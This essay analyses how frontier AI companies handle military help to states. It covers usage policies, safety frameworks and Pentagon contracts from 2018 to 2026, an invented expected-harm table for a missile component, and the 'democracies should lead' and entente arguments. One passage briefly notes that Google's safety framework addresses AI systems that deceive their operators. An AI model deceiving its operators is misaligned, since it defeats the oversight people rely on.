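# Military help from AI companies: whether it counts as harm only when the recipient is a rival

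## What military uplift is and why the recipient matters

Military uplift is the speed, quality or reach that an artificial intelligence (AI) model adds to a state's defence research, weapons development or operations. The models in question are mostly large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from vast amounts of text and code and can write software, answer technical questions and carry out long tasks on their own. A few American companies build the strongest ones, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. All three publish policies meant to keep their models from helping anyone cause mass harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have also supplied the United States Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, while keeping their services out of rival states. Together, these practices imply that helping a rival state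 with weapons is a harm, but that giving the home state the same help is a service.

Uplift is a comparison, so its size depends on the baseline. Safety researchers tend to fix the baseline in the past. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's test for biological and chemical risk, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which OpenAI measures against a 2021 baseline. For one of its own thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers as a baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is useful for judging how much AI in general has changed a danger. It works less well for deciding whether to supply a particular customer, because a ministry that Anthropic turns away in 2026 will use what is available then, either from a competitor or from whatever it can build itself.

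### The forms it takes

Developers watch most closely for uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model gives this kind of uplift when it substitutes for scarce expertise and takes a group further than its own specialists could. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework covers all four kinds of weapon, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, whereas OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risk only as an area for further research.

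Conventional weapons research covers missiles, aircraft, drones, munitions and the software that steers them. A model can speed it up through ordinary tasks such as writing simulation code or reading test logs. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gives conventional weapons research its own category. Anthropic names weapons development among the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research. Uplift does not always come from large models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces using modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. It also describes a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A frontier developer's decision to help or refuse may therefore affect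 much less than the full gain from AI.

In cyber operations, a model that can find flaws in a network can find them for the network's owner or for an intruder. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made this point about Astra, a model then unreleased. The company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" ability, its term for abilities that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. Because the skill is dual-use (it has both civilian and military applications), telling acceptable uses from harmful ones depends mostly on who the user is and whether the system's owner has agreed.

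The least visible form of uplift is help with intelligence and planning, which includes translating and sifting documents, comparing courses of action, and organising supply. This is also where companies can most easily argue that they are not helping with weapons. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, discusses a case involving the company in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. Bloomberg had reported that an American military trial of drone swarms used OpenAI's open-source models, and the company answered that the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker points out that whether it did depends on whether a tool that turns speech into digital input counts as part of the weapon or as a separate product. For measuring uplift, it is better to count the tool as part of the weapon, because the military gains a swarm that responds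 to spoken commands.

### Three layers of company rules

Three kinds of document govern this help, and they differ in what a company can do with them.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Under a framework, a company can withhold a model, filter its answers, or protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The thresholds depend on what a model can do and which threat actors (the people, groups or states that the policy assumes might misuse it) could exploit that ability. Frameworks do not usually list a company's permitted customers, but Anthropic's allows it to exempt trusted users from some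 filters, and a designated officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids every user from using Claude for weapons development or battlefield management. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives November 12 as the effective date and attributes some of the revisions to misuse in weapons development over the past year. Under the policy, however, Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The clause does not list the governments that qualify or give a test for choosing them.

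A government contract binds one customer and can loosen or tighten anything in the usage policy. The central term in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use of its system for "all lawful purposes", a version of what the industry calls all lawful uses, which means the government may do anything with the model that the law permits. OpenAI excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It supplies the models only through the cloud, behind safety filters that it runs itself, and it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. The published terms do not exclude help with designing a weapon. Shoker cautions that, for every company here, the public knows little about these contracts and the usage policies behind them are vague and often change.

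At Anthropic, then, a contract can override the usage policy, because the policy allows for that. It can't override the framework, because an officer checks the contract against the framework. Biological weapons fall under the framework, so a government customer has little room to negotiate over them. The difference matters a good deal for conventional weapons such as missiles, which fall almost entirely under the usage policy, so a contract can remove the ban.

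### Dangerous capability and permitted access

How dangerous a capability is depends on what it lets someone do that they couldn't do anyway, and how bad that would be. Whether a given user may have it depends on evidence about their intentions, controls and past conduct. A developer can therefore allow some users a dangerous capability and refuse others a harmless one. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences give vetted users adjusted safeguards in dangerous fields, while its separate policy on supported regions limits where people may use Claude, however harmless their purpose.

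Gupta and Reddie build the distinction into their definition of AI weaponization, which covers either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or its "objective immediate capability" to do so. The first part concerns the person using the system, while the second concerns only the system, so one that can design new pathogens counts as a weaponized capability whatever its developer intended. Their definition also includes systems that create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, regardless of which country benefits. Read literally, it would cover most of what the Pentagon wants from AI, so it is much more useful for classifying help than for deciding which help to refuse.

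Under an actor-neutral standard, whether a capability is dangerous does not depend on which state would use it. Under an actor-relative standard, the same help is acceptable or harmful depending on which state receives it. One can consistently apply the first to danger and the second to access, just as a pharmacist considers morphine dangerous in anyone's hands but still fills prescriptions. The United States government combined the two in its AI diffusion framework of January 2025, which Gupta and Reddie describe. The computing power used in training largely determined which models were controlled, while a system of tiers gave trusted allies easy access, denied it to countries of concern and set quotas for the rest. The Commerce Department announced within four months that it would rescind the framework.

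OpenAI now also separates the two questions in writing. The principles that accompany *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describe a partner's eligibility as "only a threshold for engagement" and then limit use for every partner. The answer to one question should not be used in place of the other, because a customer's being a democracy is no evidence that the help is mild, and a customer may still misuse a model that stays under every threshold.

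### Where nationality enters the sum

Google DeepMind (2025) defined one of its thresholds by whether misuse would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a probability multiplied by a loss, and for military help it can take this simple form:

H = Σ (a × u × p × s)

The sum covers every user who might get the help, including any who steal it or receive it second-hand. For each user, *a* is the chance of access, *u* the uplift, *p* the chance of harmful use and *s* the severity of that use.

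The recipient's nationality can affect all four terms. A company sets *a* directly when it sells to one government and blocks another, though theft and onward transfer keep it above zero for the blocked government. Uplift depends on what the state could do without the company's help, so a country with strong laboratories and models of its own gains less than one without. Most of the argument is about the chance of harmful use, because estimating it requires forecasting how a government will behave. Severity should be the same for a given weapon whoever fires it, unless the company gives less weight to deaths in some countries, which no developer claims to do.

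The expression leaves out benefits. If a faster weapons programme deters an attack, the harm it prevents should be weighed against the harm it causes, and a defender of military sales will rightly insist on this. But the same reasoning has to apply to every state, so a company that credits its own government's missiles with deterrence must also ask whether a rival's missiles deter attacks.

### An invented example: the missile component

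Suppose an AI model cuts the time a state needs to design a missile component from 24 months to 6. The uplift is the 18 months saved. Suppose also that harmful use causes 10 units of harm for each month saved, and that the company refuses any request whose expected harm exceeds 20 units. If access is certain, the expected harm from helping a recipient is 18 × 10 = 180 units, multiplied by the chance of harmful use. The example and its numbers are invented, except for one estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models.

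| Recipient | Chance of harmful use | Expected harm | Actor-neutral rule | Actor-relative rule, by alliance | Actor-relative rule, by conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | 5% | 9 | Refuse | Supply | Supply |
| Treaty ally | 5% | 9 | Refuse | Supply | Supply |
| Partner that is not a democracy | 20% | 36 | Refuse | Supply | Refuse |
| Rival | 30% | 54 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The actor-neutral rule has to use the same probability of harmful use for every state. Here it uses the highest, 30%, so the company refuses all four states. At 5%, the company would supply all four, including the rival. The rule ensures that every state gets the same decision but doesn't determine what that decision is, so its defenders still need to argue for caution.

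The two actor-relative rules give the same answer for every recipient except the partner that is not a democracy. Under an alliance test, the company would supply that partner despite an expected harm of 36, well over the company's own limit of 20 units, because the test ignores conduct. Under a conduct test, the company would refuse the partner and might also have to refuse the home state, since any recipient with more than about an 11% chance of harmful use would exceed the limit. The result therefore depends heavily on who estimates the home state's chance of harmful use, put here at 5%. A developer in the rival state might well use the same table but assign 5% to its own government and 30% to the American one, and the arithmetic would not reveal the bias. Only evidence that an outsider could check, about wars fought, civilians killed, courts and inspectors, can show which table is more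 accurate.

The expected harm also depends on the baseline. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, and the gap between leading American companies at a few months. A rival that expects an equally good model of its own in six to 12 months can wait for it and finish the component six months later, for a total of 12 to 18 months. Outside help saves it only the six to 12 months of waiting, so the expected harm drops from 54 to between 18 and 36. At the low end, even the rival would pass. The same reasoning reduces the uplift a single company gives its home state. If a competitor three months behind would take the contract, the uplift from accepting it is three months. Companies tend to make this argument more often about their competitors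 than about their customers' rivals, although the logic is the same.

Finally, the sum covers every user, so the score for helping an ally includes a term for anyone the ally passes the help to. With the original 18 months for everyone, a treaty ally scores 9 and a rival that might get the help through the ally scores 54. The sale to the ally also exceeds 20 units once the chance of the help reaching the rival is above roughly one in five.

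These disagreements produce four positions on military help. The first is to give democratic states an advantage on purpose. In Amodei's version, the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and uses it for military superiority and bargaining. The second is that companies should not be the ones to predict harmful use, and that an elected government should decide on military use within the law. The third, the actor-neutral position, is that uplift to any state weapons program (a government-run effort to develop weapons) is dangerous, including the home state's. The fourth makes access depend on a government's institutions and conduct, so the home state has to meet the same test as other states, and an ally can fail it.

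## How AI companies went from refusing military work to seeking it, 2018 to 2025

Between 2018 and 2025 the leading American AI companies went from limiting their military work to competing for it. OpenAI once banned military use outright, while Google refused to build weapons but kept working with the armed forces. Anthropic's early rules banned weapons design but did not exclude military customers. Their stated reasons also changed. In 2018 Google based its limits on the harm a technology could do, whoever used it. By early 2025 Google and OpenAI were both arguing that democracies should lead in AI, which makes the recipient's identity part of the case for helping.

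### Google's pledge of 2018

Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. Google had defended its object-detection software as "non-offensive", which Shoker regards as either a way to quiet criticism or a misunderstanding of how people and machines share decisions in war. Around the start of June, Google said that it would not renew the contract (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018).

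On 7 June Pichai published principles naming four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy". The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, although the company allowed itself to proceed where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The second was weapons, along with anything whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The other two were surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

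The list doesn't mention any country. The pledge covered American and Chinese missiles alike, so it was in effect an actor-neutral rule, though Google did not defend it in those terms. Google gave the broad reason that "such powerful technology raises equally powerful questions about its use", and offered no argument against weapons as such.

Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. The principles might not have ruled out Maven itself. The software sorted surveillance footage, and Google had banned only surveillance that broke international norms. Whether sorting footage "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the military does next. Google ended the dispute with its staff by letting the contract lapse, but it left itself room to sign a similar one.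 CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how Google or its parent, Alphabet, would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's rule was stricter, prohibiting all military use when Shoker joined in 2021. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The rewritten policy dropped the ban on military use but kept the one on weapons, telling users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and giving "develop or use weapons" as an example.

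OpenAI gave two reasons for removing its ban on "military" use. In the changelog attached to its *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for 10 January 2024 describes the update as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, gave The Intercept much the same account, then added in a second email that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". He gave the example of a project to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that these tools would help secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed such work.

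The second reason plausibly supports an exception for defensive cybersecurity software paid for by a military agency, which fits awkwardly under a blanket ban, but OpenAI removed the whole military category from its prohibited uses. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, because states can lawfully develop weapons and fight wars. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the change left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as its product did not involve weapons development "narrowly defined".

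The old ban may have had little effect. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule as the Pentagon's interest grew, and the outlet found signs that American military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The new wording did not favour any government. Felix said OpenAI still prohibited any use of its technology, "including by the military", to develop weapons or injure people. Neither he nor the changelog mentioned democracy, allies or China.

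### Anthropic writes exceptions

Anthropic never had a comparable ban. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited users from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also barred businesses from covertly tracking people, and listed "battlefield management applications" under that heading. A defence ministry could have used Claude to translate documents without breaking either rule.

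Anthropic replaced its earlier usage policy in 2024. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), published on 10 May, announced new rules on elections, high-risk uses, minors and privacy that would take effect on 6 June. It also widened the list of countries whose police could use Claude for tasks such as summarising documents. It did not mention military or intelligence customers.

Anthropic's archive now holds two versions of the policy with the same effective date and the same list of prohibited uses. Only one includes the paragraph that permits tailored government contracts. Anthropic probably added that paragraph after the May announcement without changing the date, but the copies do not show on which day.

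Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes how the company applies the paragraph, giving the example that "carefully selected government entities" may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence within the law. The bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still apply. The exceptions cover only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier below those that require Anthropic's stronger safeguards. To decide whether an agency qualifies, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and the "degree of independent and democratic oversight".

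The last factor makes permission depend partly on the recipient's institutions. This differs from wanting democracies to win a race, because an agency in a democracy could fail the test. The page dates from March 2026, though, so it is weak evidence of the wording Anthropic used in 2024.

On 7 November 2024, the same month that Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to defence and intelligence agencies. Those agencies could now use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in a system accredited for classified work. The companies said the models could help officials sort large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents, and decide faster "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that an insurer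 had used Claude with Palantir's software to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours, and that Palantir was now providing the "same asymmetric AI advantage" to the American government and its allies.

The reasons given in the announcement were speed and better decisions, which would benefit any military equally. No one in it argued that democracies ought to lead. Sankar's mention of allies shows who gets the advantage, but he did not explain why they should have it.

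Some of the military uses of Claude reported later do not clearly fit the published exceptions. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, describes reports that defence and security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Only the first clearly matches the example on the help page. Anthropic may have agreed to broader terms in its contracts, or it may read its ban on battlefield management narrowly, but the public documents do not show which.

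It is also unclear when Claude first reached classified government networks. Harris and Cho cite a June 2024 claim by Anthropic that it was the first AI company with frontier models on those networks, but in November Palantir called itself the first *industry partner* to bring Claude into classified environments. The two claims may describe separate deployments, in which case Claude was already on classified networks months before Palantir's announcement.

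### "Democracies should lead"

The new reason first appeared in a *Washington Post* opinion piece by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 25 July 2024. According to GZERO Media (2024), Altman argued that the future of AI was a contest between democratic and authoritarian visions, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. GZERO Media said the argument was not new but that his policy proposals, which included investment in infrastructure, were more detailed than before. It also detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reported that Altman wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI".

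OpenAI adopted the argument as company policy that October, just after President Biden signed the first American national security memorandum on AI, which encouraged agencies to use the technology to keep an edge over foreign adversaries. OpenAI responded in a blog post that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* quotes the post as saying that values "like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights" should guide them. When OpenAI removed its ban on military use nine months earlier, it gave none of these reasons.

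On 4 December 2024 the weapons maker Anduril and OpenAI announced that they would work together on defences against drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence. OpenAI would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats to pull together urgent information and ease the load on human operators. The companies' press release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), described an "accelerating race" with China and warned of adversaries "who don't share our commitment to freedom and democracy". Altman said that OpenAI "supports U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values".

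OpenAI's general policy still told users not to develop or use weapons. The companies said that their system would help forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", but they did not say whether a model would help aim anything. A defence that destroyed only drones would be easier to reconcile with the policy, because no one is aboard, but the companies' description of the threat also covers "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with crews. Eleven months before, Suchman had expected the new wording to permit roughly this kind of work.

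On 4 February 2025, James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reorganized Google's 2018 AI principles around three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Their post, *Responsible AI* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2025), did not mention that the new version dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue, including the lines on weapons and surveillance.

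Parts of the old list survived as general commitments. In *Responsible AI*, Google promises to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", the test it had applied to overall harm in 2018. The change moved weapons from a category that Google excluded to one that it would judge case by case. Google's reason was that "democracies should lead in AI development", and it called for companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". The wording is very close to OpenAI's. Google lists freedom, equality and respect for human rights as the guiding values, and OpenAI lists freedom, fairness and respect for human rights.

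Anthropic was using the same language that month. According to a summary, its *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the themes for the next summit. OpenAI later narrowed the idea further in a paper on its programme for partnerships with other countries, which set the goal of a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". The political argument and the sales pitch are hard to tell apart here, because OpenAI is one of the few companies that build such AI.

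None of these statements defines a democracy or says what a government would have to do to stop counting as one. Only Anthropic's help page includes anything like a test.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could pay each company up to $200 million but had not promised the full amount (CDAO 2025). The money would fund "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, across a range of missions. The office's chief said the purpose was to support soldiers and keep a "strategic advantage over our adversaries", as quoted in Engadget's *US government is giving leading AI companies a bunch of cash*.

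Google received the award five months after dropping its pledge. Kelly (2025), who runs its federal business, said the contract built on a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon". That is true, since Google had kept up its non-weapons work throughout, but it leaves out Maven. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), xAI announced that the department could now buy its products. Its chatbot, Grok, had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) called xAI's inclusion perhaps the more surprising one.

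### What explains the change

There are several explanations for why AI companies went from refusing military work to seeking it, and they differ mostly on timing. The order of events rules out some of them more firmly than others.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made drones central to how people think about war, which may be why OpenAI's first big defence project was an anti-drone system. But the invasion does not explain the timing well, since OpenAI kept its ban for nearly two years afterwards and Google kept its pledge for almost three. The war probably made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley, but the announcements by Anduril and OpenAI, by Anthropic and Palantir, and by Google in 2025 do not mention Ukraine, so they are not direct evidence of that.

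The companies' own statements support the China explanation much better. Anduril and OpenAI named China, and Google wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership. But OpenAI changed its rule before it made this argument. When it changed the rule in January 2024, it talked about clarity and cybersecurity. It may have had China in mind without saying so, or it may have found a better justification once it had military customers. Google is the only one of the three that published the argument and the rule change together, so the China explanation fits Google best.

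Washington's politics explain some steps but not others. President Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025 can't have started the shift. Google dropped its pledge 15 days later, but OpenAI had changed its policy a year before, under Biden, and Anthropic had written its exceptions by the middle of 2024. The Palantir partnership became public two days after Trump's election, but its classified system was already running Claude, so the companies must have agreed on it earlier. The Biden administration's encouragement may have helped the shift along, since OpenAI adopted its "democracies" argument in direct response to Biden's memorandum.

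Reporters first pointed to revenue as the explanation. Within days of OpenAI's change, Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that it could open a "lucrative" defence market. The sums so far are small. Harris and Cho compare Anthropic's $200 million award with its annualised revenue, which the company put at $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion that May. Even if the Pentagon paid the full ceiling in one year, it would come to about 1.4% of the first figure and 0.4% of the second. The comparison somewhat understates the possible importance of revenue, because Anthropic was smaller when it signed and a company deciding in 2024 would have been thinking about future contracts. A classified deployment also helps a company sell to banks and other cautious customers. But Anthropic was willing to lose its Pentagon business in early 2026 over two uses it would not allow,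 so revenue is unlikely to have been its only motive.

The weakest explanation is that better safeguards made military work safe enough to accept. There is little sign that improved safeguards caused any of the rule changes. Google implied something like it when it wrote that years of research had "deepened our understanding" of AI's risks, and it published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day. But the additions dealt with theft of models, misuse of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that deceive their operators, and Google did not describe a test of how a model performs in military use. Two months before OpenAI's change, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most available systems "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", as The Intercept reported. In December 2025, five months after the contracts, Britain's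 AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, according to Harris and Cho. Safeguards probably did improve over the period, and Anthropic's exceptions depend on them, which is a real constraint if the company enforces it.

Competition with China is hard to separate from Washington politics as a motive, because the US government itself was presenting AI as a race with China. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described the government's view that way on the day of the Anduril deal. A company that wanted to please the administration would have written the same press release as one that sincerely feared Chinese AI. Revenue is almost as hard to separate from conviction, since an American company can make money and help democracies lead through the same sale to the American military. Each company may also have acted partly because a competitor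 had, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google changed their rules within about 13 months of each other.

Internal emails or contract drafts could help distinguish these motives. A case in which the motives conflict could also help, such as a profitable contract with a friendly government that is not a democracy, or an unprofitable one with a democracy that has little influence in Washington. The six steps from 2018 to 2025 involve only the American military and its contractors, so none of them is such a case.

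## The case for giving democratic states an advantage

The argument for deliberately arming democracies with AI combines a forecast about military power with a judgement about governments. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. Powerful AI will change the military balance so much that a state without it could hardly defend itself against a state that has it.
2. Rival states will build powerful AI even if Western developers hold back.
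3. Governments that answer to voters, courts and legislatures are less likely than autocracies to use that power for conquest or repression.
4. So withholding AI from accountable governments raises total harm, because it leaves the advantage with the states most likely to abuse it.

Someone can accept this argument and still think military AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, because its conclusion depends on the benefit of deterrence, which a total of expected harm doesn't include.

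### The entente strategy

Amodei made the best-known version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, and he worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He therefore thought democracies would have to work deliberately to gain the upper hand. His "current guess" at how to do so was the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

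Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead for "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that backed its efforts to promote democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

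A democratic lead in AI would also have uses short of war. Amodei imagined democracies providing information and AI services that autocracies could not block, and dissidents carrying an AI adviser skilled in bringing down dictators. He thought the democracies probably wouldn't need propaganda of their own.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pictured a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to each of military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He suggested that a nation even three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

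Amodei makes this forecast by analogy and gives no estimate. He also allows that the physical world may slow such a system down, as it surely would in weapons work, where a new missile still needs a factory and a test range. Even a much smaller gain could decide a war, though, so the forecast doesn't have to be exact. The companies face a bigger difficulty because the forecast concerns a future system, while their contracts supply present ones. Helping a ministry sort documents in 2026 barely affects the balance of power he has in mind. To justify that help on his grounds, a defender has to add that armed forces need practice with today's models to use later ones well.

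### The limits of January 2026

Amodei kept the strategy in *The Adolescence of Technology* but put limits on it. He still wanted democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and he gave this as Anthropic's reason for supplying defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies. But when he ranked the actors he feared most, he put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

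Amodei fears that democracies could also abuse AI tools, because so few people are needed to run them. Dictators and elected leaders both depend on police, soldiers and clerks, some of whom will refuse an inhumane order. In a democracy, this helps to stop the army from turning on its own public. A drone army controlled by a handful of operators lacks that safeguard. Amodei thinks some democracies are already losing their safeguards, and he compares democratic states to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

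Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies it to four tools. He rules out mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda altogether. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate defensive uses, so he asks for great care with them and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. His greatest fear is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". By June he had turned some of this into proposals for American law. These would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, bar the government from using them against Americans, and stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies for surveillance.

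For domestic uses, the rule is stricter than the law. Amodei gives the example of a government recording every conversation on public streets, which he thinks the American constitution would probably allow. Until recently nobody could have gone through so many conversations, but AI could transcribe them and map the loyalties of most citizens. A contract that permits all lawful uses might allow this.

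The rule restricts much less abroad, where it permits nearly every form of conventional military help. Designing missiles or breaking into foreign networks wouldn't make a democracy more like an autocracy, because both kinds of state already do these things. A war of conquest would presumably break the rule, but by the time it began the government would already have the weapons. Anthropic's published policy makes exceptions for government customers but still forbids them to use its models for weapons design, so on paper the company permits less than its chief executive's argument would justify.

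### How the same research becomes protective or harmful

Suppose engineers in the United States and China use the same model to make drones harder to jam. Amodei says drones have played a key part in defending Ukraine and expects them to matter as much in defending Taiwan. He also warns that a vast swarm of autonomous drones could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen. The engineering is identical in the two countries, so judging it protective in one and harmful in the other depends entirely on a forecast of how each government will behave.

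The argument distinguishes allies from rivals only through its third premise, that accountable governments abuse power less. The forecast about military power applies to every state. So does the claim that rivals will build powerful AI anyway, since a Chinese engineer could say the same about the Americans with strong evidence. Without the premise about accountability, the argument would justify every government in arming itself as fast as it could.

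That premise covers both repression and conquest, and Amodei offers much more evidence on the first. He can point to the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs and to the Chinese population's lack of say in what its rulers do. But voters can punish a government for spying on them, while the foreigners it attacks have no vote. In 2003 the United States and Britain, both democracies, invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. A defender can fairly reply that democracies only need to be less dangerous on average, and cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of the alternative. However, an average across regimes is little help in deciding whether a particular government should get a particular weapon.

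Amodei's June 2026 essay partly addresses this problem. He proposes a coalition that would start with like-minded democracies and later admit less natural partners that met its standards. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression, so membership would depend partly on conduct, much as OpenAI's partnership principles limit use for every partner. He does not explain who would decide whether a founding member still met the standards, or whether the others could expel one that didn't.

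### Will rivals build it anyway?

No Western company can end China's AI programme by staying out of the race. Amodei calls China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. He also calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck, says China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and warns that selling them to China would give its industry "a giant boost". If he is right about the bottleneck, how fast China advances depends a good deal on what Western companies do.

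In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described the task for democracies as largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". The paper cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Chinese laboratories still stay close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to chip smuggling and the use of American computing power through foreign data centres, so some of China's AI development relies on Western hardware.

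The supply of AI chips is also unusually concentrated. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making them are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Denying access to chips should therefore be easier than denying access to nuclear equipment was, as long as AI progress keeps depending on computing power. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling without that assumption.

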